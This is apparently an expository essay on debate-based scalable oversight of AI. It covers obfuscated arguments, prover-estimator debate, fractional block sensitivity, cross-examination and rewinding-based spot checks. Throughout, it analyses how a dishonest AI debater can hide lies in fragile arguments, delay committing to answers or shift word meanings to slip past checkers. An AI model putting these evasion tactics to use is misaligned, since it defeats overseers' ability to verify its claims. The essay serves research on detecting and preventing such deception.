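| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

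Exactly one of the four leaves is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten such divisions there are 1,024 leaves, and still only one is false. To find it, someone would have to settle ten statements that neither debater can settle. The honest debater can say only that each leaf has about a 99.9% chance of being true, which the dishonest debater also believes.

The person making an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the error is, so even a complete confession would not help the judge find it. By contrast, questioning a bookkeeper who enters an invoice twice on purpose might reveal the false entry, because the bookkeeper knows where it is.

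Nobody would accept the leaves in the table as an argument about physics. In ordinary language, the subclaims have to be relevant and the implications are looser, but Barnes and Christiano expect the same process to work. After enough steps, the debater has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected many false but relevant claims to assume. Enough of these make it easy to defend something false.

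### Physics arguments, honest and dishonest

Barnes and Christiano built dishonest trees of this sort for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node was a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. Together, the dishonest answers below a node were supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, answering "yes" to two subquestions was meant to show that something speeds up. The flaw could be a step where the implication failed, or a dishonest answer that was obviously worse than the honest one.

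They saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every node. Near the top, where an opponent has to choose which branch to follow, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, they could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

Obfuscated arguments don't show how the debater reached the answer, but honest arguments often don't either, so this doesn't reliably tell them apart. A physicist may see the answer quickly, after years of similar problems, and then has to justify that intuition to a layperson or set out a much longer argument that doesn't rely on it. Obfuscated arguments are also long, and a single false step can ruin them. Barnes and Christiano started to draw up two honest trees to see whether honest arguments were any better in this respect.

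The trees soon had 20 to 30 nodes each, but neither was close to complete. In the tree about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf. Barnes and Christiano thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of that tree's nodes. Repairing that node would have meant going back to discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including the slight buoyancy from the air.

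The two sides hardly disagreed at the leaves, where their largest difference was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. People who judged single steps of Ought's film-review arguments gave estimates that varied by far more than these few percentage points.

A difference of four percentage points matters a great deal when every leaf has to be true. If there are 30 leaves and each independently has a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is 97%. So a difference that is almost invisible at any one leaf could determine whether the judge accepts the whole argument.

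This evidence is only suggestive, because Barnes and Christiano built the trees themselves and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also thought that people might not be naturally good at this strategy and that AI models might be better at it. How much obfuscation helped was less clear in debates without fixed rounds, because a dishonest debater had many other ways to confuse the judge.

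Barnes and Christiano thought the natural next step was to let the honest debater argue that the other side's argument looks suspicious, but they saw that an expert's suspicion can be hard to divide into steps that a layperson can check. It may be only a sense, from having solved many problems, that one approach makes things messy and another is cleaner. That may still be a good reason for the expert to distrust an argument.

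### Which arguments can still be trusted

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, a judge can trust only arguments whose flaws someone would find by following branches at random. An argument can qualify by being small enough for such a search to find even one flaw, or by being robust, so that its conclusion is correct unless many steps are wrong.

Spot checks work much better when it takes many false leaves to ruin a conclusion than when it takes only one. If one false leaf among 1,024 can ruin the conclusion, checking 100 leaves at random will find it only about one time in ten. Suppose instead that the conclusion holds unless at least a tenth of the leaves are false. If that many were false, 29 random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time.

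A "small" argument here can still be much larger than a person could read, because its size is judged relative to the computation available for training the models. Barnes and Christiano expect debaters of limited power to help judges answer only questions in the complexity class MA, which is probably much smaller than PSPACE. The letters stand for Merlin, who writes a complete proof of reasonable length, and Arthur, who checks it quickly and may use random numbers.

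One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand and quote from each other's during the debate. The reply was that this was close to how debate might run in practice, but would work only for arguments short enough to write down. Limiting debate to such arguments removes much of its original appeal, because a model trained to imitate a human judge could then check every step.

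Many important decisions probably have no supporting argument that a layperson could check at every step. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they could not write such an argument for it in a reasonable time. An AI model may likewise have learned concepts that quickly give it the right answer but don't help it find a flaw in an argument made for people. Iterated amplification has the same problem, since a person may divide a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

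They saw two possible ways forward. One was to find reasons to trust what models have learned from data without checking each conclusion through debate. The other was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, takes a related approach by requiring arguments whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities of their subclaims change slightly.

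## How far the conclusion depends on any single part

If an argument has 100 steps, and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%. A conclusion that needs only a majority of its parts to be true is much safer. If it rests on 99 independent parts, each just 60% likely to be true, the chance that at least 50 are true is about 98%.

The aggregator also determines how hard it is to hide a lie, because a spot check is much more likely to find one when a liar has to falsify many parts. In 2025 and 2026, theorists of debate worked out how many checks an overseer needs for different aggregators.

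### When every step has to be right

More hopefully, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, an improvement that barely changes the score on a test of single questions makes the feasible task ten times longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 690.

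Repeating each step can help even more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models play the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg, one disk at a time. They made every move a separate subtask and sampled answers to it until one answer was k votes ahead of all others. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote goes wrong with probability

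1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))<sup>k</sup>).

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, so a million steps would all be right about 36% of the time. A lead of four votes raises that to about 99%. The system completed more than a million steps without an error.

The method works only if the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one and the samples do not all go wrong together. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers in a faulty format because they expected such answers to contain other mistakes. They also took the division into steps as given. Voting corrects accidental errors within a step, but it does not correct a list of steps designed to mislead.

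Real agents do not fail as evenly as the formula assumes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats the assumption of independent errors as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. It cites a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered.

This kind of clustering makes an overseer's work easier. Suppose there are 100 tasks of 100 steps each, with 100 errors in all. If the errors fall at random, about 63 tasks contain at least one, and checking one random step in a bad task will usually miss it. If ten tasks have ten errors each, the other 90 are clean, and checking one random step in a bad task finds an error one time in ten. But someone who hides an error on purpose will avoid clusters and use no more false steps than the conclusion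 requires.

### Making Alice find the mistake

Obfuscated arguments defeat Bob under the older rules of debate, because he has to point to a wrong step that neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules that give Alice the burden of finding a mistake. She is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is to be true.
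2. Alice divides her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The judge checks whether these probabilities agree with the one that Bob gave for the whole claim. Alice has already said whether that figure was too high, too low or about right. She gains points if there is a mismatch in the direction she named, and loses points if it is in the other direction.
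5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she disputes, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim.

After the last division, the judge rules on the remaining claim directly. If Bob's probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains more the further off it was, and Bob loses the same amount. The stakes rise each round by a fixed factor, large enough that a clear win in one round outweighs the results of all earlier rounds.

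Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the whole claim is false and gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. If those chances were independent, they would imply a 37% chance that the whole claim is true, and Alice could score points for the mismatch. But Bob can make his estimates depend on one another by saying, for example, that if the first 99 subclaims are true, the last is certainly false. His estimates then imply that exactly one subclaim is false, which is consistent with his answer that the whole claim is false.

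Alice now has to dispute one of the subclaims. If she says that 99% is too low, she is right 99 times out of 100 and gains 0.01 of the stake each time. One time in 100, she has picked the false subclaim and loses 0.99 of the stake. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

More generally, Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. In the proof, he finds them by correcting his estimates repeatedly. Whenever some strategy of Alice's would beat his estimates, he adjusts them to remove her advantage, and the proof puts a limit on how many adjustments he can need.

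### What stability buys

An honest Alice who relies on the same kind of argument has little advantage over a dishonest Bob. Even if all 100 subclaims are true, Bob can give exactly the same figures. He is then completely wrong about the whole claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice gains only a hundredth of the stake, whichever subclaim she disputes. If the claim were false, the judge would see the same thing in 99 debates out of 100.

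Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore require *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. In their illustration, someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. If Alice has a stable division of a true claim and knows the answers to her own subclaims, she can secure a minimum score on average, whatever Bob does. One stable division is enough, even if other divisions of the same claim are unstable.

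The protection against false claims does not depend on the arguments being stable. Even if Alice divides a false claim into subclaims that nobody can settle, Bob can keep her average score close to zero. An overseer who uses these rules without knowing whether the arguments are stable therefore risks rejecting true claims, but gives Alice no reason to make false ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof. The proof concerns averages over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right verdict on any particular one. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. The formula contains a factor of 2<sup>2q</sup> for q subclaims, which is about a million for ten subclaims and too large for any computer to handle for a hundred. The theorem is therefore practical only for divisions into a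 few parts, and the 100 subclaims above only illustrate the idea.

The version of 23 July 2026 also corrects the definition of stability, because an error in the original had invalidated the main theorem. The original definition limited how much each subclaim's probability could change given the answers to earlier subclaims, while the corrected one limits the change in each subclaim's overall probability.

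The difference matters when errors are correlated. Suppose a claim needs a majority of 99 subclaims, and all 99 are true. A dishonest Bob could say there is a 2% chance that 50 of them, picked at random, are all false. His probabilities would then be off by about 1 percentage point for each subclaim, but by 2 points for the conclusion. The old definition did not count this as a small change, because Bob's probability for a subclaim, given that 49 others are false, might be far from the truth. It allowed only errors that were nearly independent, and 50 such errors would almost never occur together.

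Alice can make an argument more stable by adding evidence. If she is defending a piece of software, for example, she can supply so many tests that Bob could doubt any one of them and still conclude that the code probably works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable divisions exist when each human judgment in an argument has enough independent evidence behind it. Their construction replaces each judgment with a majority vote over separate pieces of evidence, a method of error correction that they trace to John von Neumann.

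The judge still has to decide whether the pieces of evidence are independent, and asking about them one at a time does not reveal this. Ten safety tests with the same blind spot would look like ten independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a judge could tell in general.

### Did this solve the problem of obfuscation?

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is for methods that keep dividing a question. Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed and added that most later oversight experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

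Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why this wasn't a bigger change, since most people who had worried about obfuscation should presumably worry much less if it no longer helps a dishonest debater win. Barnes replied that preventing such wins had never been the hard part, because an overseer can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was telling which of those arguments were honest, and Barnes did not think the new rules solved the examples from 2020.

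Barnes seems right about that, since the fragile argument with 100 subclaims fails whether or not it is honest. But judges can ignore suspicious arguments only if they can recognise them, and the theorem provides a way to do this that also gives debaters a reason to look for better arguments. How useful this is depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes thought that honest players in the physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

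Pfau suggested a test in which two debaters see a textbook proof of theorem X and argue about whether it uses theorem Y, while the judge does not see the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about what mathematicians would find natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in that case. Much research advice depends on the same sort of taste.

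Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power, such as two copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to spot errors in Bob's probabilities that he could not have avoided, and the guarantee fails.

### How well a lie can hide

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules that do not need a well-informed Bob. Three of the four researchers had found and fixed the mistake in the definition of stability. The four measure how fragile an argument is by its *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, which complexity theorists already used for other purposes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the corrected definition of stability amounts to an upper limit on ρ.

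Alice gives an answer to every part, and the aggregator turns her answers into a conclusion. A set of parts is *sensitive* if reversing her answers to all the parts in it, and to no others, would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive set B a weight w<sub>B</sub> of zero or more. Then ρ is the largest total weight that is possible when the sets containing any one part weigh at most 1 together:

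ρ = max Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>B containing i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every part i.

Suppose Alice says that three parts are all true. If the conclusion needs all three, each part is a sensitive set by itself and can have weight 1, so ρ is 3. If the conclusion needs only any two of the three, overturning it takes two reversals. Each part belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so each pair can have weight ½. These weights add up to 1.5, which is the largest possible total, so ρ is 1.5.

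Alice can use these weights to hide her lies. Suppose she picks a sensitive set at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and lies about exactly the parts in it. Her conclusion is then false, but each part is false at most 1/ρ of the time. A checker who inspects one part therefore has at most a 1/ρ chance of finding a lie, whichever part it is. That chance is one in three when the conclusion needs all three parts and two in three when it needs two of them.

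The checker has a matching problem. Give each part i a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that the parts in every sensitive set weigh at least 1 together, and make the total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>i in B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive set B.

A standard theorem about such problems guarantees that both have the same answer. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the liar's problem as packing sensitive sets together and the checker's as hitting all of them. The checker can also use the weights for spot checks, by inspecting part i with probability t<sub>i</sub>/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the parts that Alice lied about form a sensitive set, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. The check therefore finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ.

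Li and colleagues build their debate around this rule. Alice divides her claim and answers every part, and she loses at once if the aggregator does not produce her claim from those answers. Bob then works out ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses because her argument is too fragile. Otherwise Bob draws a part at random according to the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer by dividing that part again. After d divisions they reach a leaf, which the judge decides.

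Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false. If her claim is false and her argument passes the test for fragility, he draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. That answer is the claim in the next round, so the same reasoning applies again. After d rounds, the debate has reached a false leaf, or Alice has already lost, with probability at least

ρ<sup>−d</sup>.

This holds whatever Alice does and however much she knows. An honest Alice who has a suitable tree and can answer the questions in it always wins. Each debater therefore does best by following the rules honestly, regardless of the other's strategy. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. The new guarantee also applies to each question separately, not just on average like the older one.

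### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, an AI agent doing social science research. Alice is trying to justify an assumption in a statistical model, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 published papers, so at least 50 must meet both conditions.

If Alice says that 66 papers support the assumption but it is unjustified, at most 49 of them really do, so she is lying about at least 17. Checking one of the 66 at random exposes a lie at least 26% of the time, and 11 such checks have a more than 95% chance of exposing at least one lie, without Bob needing his own opinion about any of the papers.

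If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie about one of them may be enough to make her claim false. Checking one paper at random then has only a 2% chance of finding the lie. An overseer would need about 149 independent draws for a 95% chance, so reading all 50 papers would be quicker.

| Papers Alice counts as support | Fewest lies if her claim is false | ρ | Random draws for a 95% chance of finding a lie |
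|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 5 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 26 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 149 |

Alice wants to tell as few lies as possible, so she would rather count 50 papers than 66. A limit on ρ prevents this. If the limit is 4, she has to count at least 66 papers, which means telling at least 17 lies if the assumption is unjustified. The limit can also make an honest debater lose. If exactly 60 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice loses even though the assumption is justified by the agreed standard.

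The difference becomes much larger when parts are themselves divided. Suppose the question of how to judge each paper is divided too, and the tree has three levels of division. With ρ = 4 at every division, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 191 debates are enough to catch it 95% of the time. That is very little checking if each division has 99 parts, because the tree then has 970,299 leaves. With ρ = 50, one debate may have only a 1 in 125,000 chance of catching the false claim, and the overseer needs about 374,000 debates to reach the same 95%.

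Parts don't have to count equally. Suppose the company with two departments lists entries worth 500,000, each either correct or invented, and claims only that it spent at least 450,000. If the claim is false, the invented entries must add up to more than 50,000. Bob can give each entry a weight equal to its amount divided by 50,000, for a total of 10, and draw entries with a chance proportional to their weight. If the claim is false, he has at least a 10% chance of picking an invented entry on each draw, and about a 95% chance of picking at least one in 29 draws.

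If the company had claimed to have spent exactly 500,000, one invented entry for a box of pencils would make the claim false. In that case, ρ is the number of entries in the ledger. Overseers can sometimes make work much easier to check by asking for a less exact claim.

### Why cleverer rules would not help much

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if the overseer can learn about the leaves only by asking for human judgments one at a time. They give the checker every advantage. It sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help it, chooses each question in the light of the earlier answers, and may talk to Alice as much as it likes. If every division has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaves are different questions, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε still needs at least

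(1 − 2ε) ρ<sup>d</sup>

questions. For an error rate of 5% and three divisions, that is 58 questions when ρ is 4 and 112,500 when ρ is 50. The debates in the example take a little over three times as many.

The proof uses the liar's weights. At the top division, the checker looks into some sensitive set at most a fraction 1/ρ of the time. Each part of that set contains another such set, and so on down to the leaves. Reversing the answers to these leaves reverses the conclusion, but each question the checker asks adds at most ρ<sup>−d</sup> to its chance of touching one of them. If it never does, it sees exactly what it would have seen had the claim been true.

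Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, had already studied how such quantities behave when one function feeds into another. Li and colleagues note that this older theory gives the same ρ<sup>d</sup> for trees with independent leaves.

This result supports Barnes's view of obfuscation. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes said that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly an overseer gets evidence about who is dishonest. ρ<sup>d</sup> measures this trade-off exactly. An argument can be deep or fragile, but if it is both, checking it takes too many questions, and an honest argument of that kind is still as hard to check as a dishonest one.

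### Arguments that the theorem does not help with

These rules don't help with long deductions. If a conclusion needs all q of its parts, ρ is q, and ρ<sup>d</sup> is the number of leaves in the tree. With ten parts in each division and three levels of division, the overseer could read all 1,000 leaves once or run about 3,000 random debates for a 95% chance of finding a single false leaf. One of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October failed because of one wrong sign. Any limit on ρ low enough to save much work would have rejected an honest proof of that form.

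Li and colleagues regard the limit as natural for matters of human judgment. They would be suspicious of an argument that depends on vague judgments at every step and would collapse if any one of them were wrong. That seems reasonable for a claim about social science, but it is more troubling for a safety argument such as "the model can't escape, because every one of these twelve barriers holds." If all twelve barriers are necessary, the conclusion is fragile however it is worded.

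The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the aggregator, and that it gives the right conclusion whenever the answers to the parts are right. The double entry in the company's accounts breaks the second assumption, because Alice's answers about the two departments are both true and Bob has no false answer to draw. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the aggregator may reject a division that people cannot easily confirm is valid, and Alice then loses, but somebody still has to notice that the division is faulty.

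The example with 99 papers has a similar weakness. If all 99 rely on the same faulty data set, the agreed majority rule may lead to a false conclusion even if Alice never lies. Drawing papers at random tests whether she has described the literature correctly, but not whether the papers are reliable enough to count toward the majority.

Finally, the theory treats human judgment as a black box, called an oracle, that answers one question at a time and is always right. Real judges sometimes make mistakes, and the more debates there are, the more likely it is that at least one is decided wrongly. Suppose a judge decides 1% of leaves wrongly at random. In the three-division example with ρ = 4, an honest Alice has to win all 191 debates, which she would do only about 15% of the time. The overseer could forgive a few losses, but would then need several hundred debates to distinguish her 1% loss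 rate from a liar's rate of about 2.5%. With ρ = 50, the two rates are almost identical, and distinguishing them would take more than a billion debates.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because repetition does not average them out. Irving wrote in 2025 that the theory of debate starts from a computation that would give a safe answer if people carried it out in full. Debate only lets people skip most of the steps. If people reliably misjudge some kind of leaf, for instance because they like optimistic claims about new safety methods, an honest check of the whole tree would also reach the wrong answer.

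The lower bound depends on treating human judgment as a black box, so a better protocol would have to use more than answers to single questions. In complexity theory, a checker can achieve much more if it can examine the program behind the answers. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because it would mean being able to "read the code" of a person. They see more hope in drawing on Bob's own ability to solve the problems that Alice solves, which their rules leave unused. Another option is a single-prover proof, which doesn't need Bob but requires Alice to fix the whole computation at the start.

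## Fixing the parts before any of them is inspected

In the example of the 99 papers, 11 random checks were enough because Alice had already named the 66 papers she counted as support. Suppose she says only that 66 of the 99 support the assumption, when in fact 49 do, and waits to hear which papers Bob wants to read. She can then tell the truth about each paper he picks. Bob can prove her wrong only after finding 34 papers that don't support the assumption, which takes about 67 papers on average.

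A written list would have prevented this. Holding Alice to her answers is harder when the parts of a task depend on one another, because a small change to an early answer can change which later answers are correct.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know what is in dispute

A debater can also put off deciding what a word means. Suppose department A has a budget of 310,000. By the end of the year it has paid 300,000 and still owes 20,000 for December. Alice claims that it spent less than its budget, and that her figure for spending includes every bill for the year. If "spent" means "paid", her claim about the budget is true and her claim about the bills is false. If it means "was billed for", the total is 320,000, so her claim about the budget is false and her claim about the bills is true. Alice can defend either claim, as long as she learns which one Bob disputes before she has to define the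 word.

Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination to stop this trick. Bob questions a copy of Alice that was saved before the dispute began and doesn't know which claim he will attack. If the copy answers "paid", Bob disputes the claim about the bills. He could have asked for a definition at the start, but he would have had to foresee every word whose meaning might shift.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines cross-examination as questioning separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate. With a language model, this can mean running it several times or deleting the earlier messages from its context. In theory, cross-examination extends what debaters with unlimited computing power can prove from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Each copy answers one question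 without seeing the other questions, so the answers behave like entries in a huge unwritten document whose contents were fixed in advance.

This is probably the easiest of these methods to use in practice, since anyone who can save a conversation can try it. But it only exposes contradictions. Copies that learned the same falsehood in training will all repeat it, and copies of an honest model may disagree by accident.

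### One disputed step in a complete argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, but having experts read a whole contract to produce one training example would be far too expensive. They propose the following debate:

1. Alice writes out the whole argument for her answer, including what she expects a person would say wherever it calls for human judgment.
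2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and to the earlier lines that it relies on.
3. The judge reads only those lines. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the task himself and comparing. She can't repair the step, because the argument was complete before he pointed to it. The later result about a judge who reads 23 bits of a million-operation computation works similarly, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In Alice and Bob's debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to do the task once, even against an opponent with no limits. If human judgments never vary, the judge has to answer at most one question, however long the argument is.

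People's judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that allows for disagreement. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and has to decide whether one study is clearly flawed. She says there is a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. If Bob accepts the figure, a random draw decides how the rest of the review treats the study.

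Neither debater may control that draw. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the two numbers are added and the whole-number part dropped. The study counts as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. If Bob's number is 0.6 and Alice's is 0.9, the result is 0.5 and the study counts as flawed. Had Alice seen Bob's number first, she could have chosen 0.3, making the result 0.9 and preventing the study from being counted as flawed. The protocol therefore takes the numbers from separate copies of the debaters.

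The number of questions for the judge still doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can be enormous. Suppose a shift of one percentage point in people's judgments changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point. The published protocol then requires the judge to collect about 20 million human answers on the disputed step, because Alice's figure has to be right to within a fraction of a percentage point. If the final answer is ten times as sensitive to people's judgments, the judge needs a hundred times as many human answers.

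The main drawback is that Alice has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check with enough patience. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 1,000 steps that only another model could follow, and each one takes 1,000 more steps to explain to a person. The full argument then has a million steps, which a computer can easily write. If each of those also needs 1,000 steps of explanation, the argument has a billion steps, and further layers soon make it impossible to write.

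If Alice instead explained only the step that Bob points to, she could use an obfuscated argument like those from the physics debates. Writing everything down helps Bob more than a promise to explain any step on request, because it puts every step where he can check it.

### Why a single AI cannot prove everything

Debate also needs a Bob who can and will expose Alice. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that an overseer may not have two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Complexity theorists have known for decades that a single untrusted adviser, or prover, can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. However, the methods for doing this need an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment.

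*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that this obstacle has no general solution. A random oracle is a black box that gives each new question a random answer, and the same answer whenever that question is asked again. No method lets a prover give short, quickly checkable proofs for all computations that consult one. This remains true if the checker can question the prover over many rounds, and even if the method only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

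Chen and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of fragile computations. Suppose a task asks a person 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. One false answer reverses the report, so a few spot checks will probably miss the error, and nothing Alice says can settle the unchecked questions. Making her write down her answers in advance doesn't help, because the false one looks like the rest, whereas in a debate Bob would point to it.

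The theorem rules out a method that works for every black box. Narrower methods could still work, because human judgments are not random and many tasks are less fragile than counting yeses. One of Chen and colleagues' methods consults the black box just once, but works only if a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple kind of formula, gives all the black box's answers. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so checking one random point almost always exposes a false one. Any database can be put into this form, but nobody knows of such a formula for human judgment.

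### Spot checks on one AI

Another of their methods is for tasks that can tolerate some wrong answers. A task is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers change, which also keeps its fractional block sensitivity to at most 1/ε. To support a false output, Alice has to falsify more than that fraction. If her answers are fixed, the chance that q random checks all miss is therefore less than

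(1 − ε)<sup>q</sup>.

If ε is 5%, 59 checks catch her at least 95% of the time, whether the task involves a thousand human answers or a million. The number of checks needed is on the order of 1/ε.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest overseers could make tasks robust by rewording questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against accidental mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily make lying harder. Suppose one of 1,000 questions decides the output, and five people answer each question. Alice now has to falsify three answers out of 5,000, a smaller share than one in 1,000. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a precise guarantee, and which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

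The method also has to stop Alice from choosing her answers after she hears which ones the checker wants. She first proves, in an exchange with the checker, that her record of questions and answers leads to the output she claims. The checker then picks entries from the record. With the 99 papers, Alice could safely tell the truth about whatever Bob picked. With this method, if her output is false, true answers would very probably conflict with her proof, and false answers would fail when the checker asks a person.

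This is enough when all of a task's questions are fixed in advance, but in many tasks the later questions depend on earlier answers. In the caffeine review, people first judge which studies are flawed, and later questions concern only the studies that remain. Suppose the first stage has 100 of these judgments and one wrong answer is allowed. There are then 101 acceptable records of that stage, the true one and 100 with a single change, and each may lead to different later questions. Once Alice hears which later questions the checker has picked, she can choose the early record that makes those questions easiest for her.

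Chen and colleagues prevent this by having Alice send a checksum, a number computed from the record, for every stage before the checking starts. In this example, a simple checksum could be the sum of the question numbers answered yes. Changing one answer raises or lowers the total by that question's number, so all 101 acceptable records have different totals and only one can match the total Alice sent. The total takes up 13 bits, compared with 100 for the answers. To allow for more than one wrong answer, they use error-correcting codes, whose checksums get longer as the number of tolerated errors grows.

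The checker then works backwards. Alice proves that the output follows from the recorded answers, that the last stage's questions follow from the earlier answers, and so on back to the original task, using records that match her checksums. Each stage needs a proof of its own, and the stages have to share the tolerance for errors. With d stages, the number of human answers that the checker needs is roughly proportional to

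(d/ε) (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d).

Ten stages therefore take about 30 times as many as one.

Stages differ from the levels in the decomposition trees that Li and colleagues studied, where the overhead was ρ<sup>d</sup>. If a tree's leaf questions are all fixed in advance, they form a single stage, however deep the tree is. But with ρ = 4 at each of three divisions, a liar may be able to overturn the conclusion by falsifying about one leaf in 64. The task then tolerates errors in at most about 1/64 of the leaves, so 1/ε is about 64, the same as ρ<sup>d</sup>.

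Alice can avoid the overhead of stages by committing to her whole record with a Merkle hash, a short fingerprint that lets her later reveal single entries and show that they belong to the record. With 2/ε random checks, she escapes detection at most about 14% of the time, regardless of the number of stages, and repeating the procedure lowers that rate. The guarantee holds only if she cannot find two different records with the same fingerprint.

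### Rewinding the AI

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid relying on cryptography in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. OpenAI and Anthropic had just published AI-written refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Other researchers had built on those refutations to find a faster way to solve a problem whose difficulty protects elliptic-curve encryption. Hash functions rest on different assumptions, but those are also unproven.

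Their method, published in October 2026, uses the fact that an overseer often controls the machine on which a model runs:

1. Alice carries out the task and keeps a complete record of it, in a coded form that makes tampering easier to detect.
2. The checker saves her state.
3. The checker asks for one entry in the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another.

Alice does not remember earlier requests, so her answer to any one request cannot depend on the others. This is equivalent to her handing over the whole record. The checker uses a small number of requests to confirm that the record leads to the claimed output, and compares a random sample of the recorded human answers with what people actually say. The checker again needs on the order of 1/ε answers from people. This number does not increase with the number of stages, and the guarantee holds even if Alice has unlimited computing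 power.

In effect, the checker cross-examines Alice without Bob's help. Robustness makes this possible because a false output then requires so many false answers that random checks can find one.

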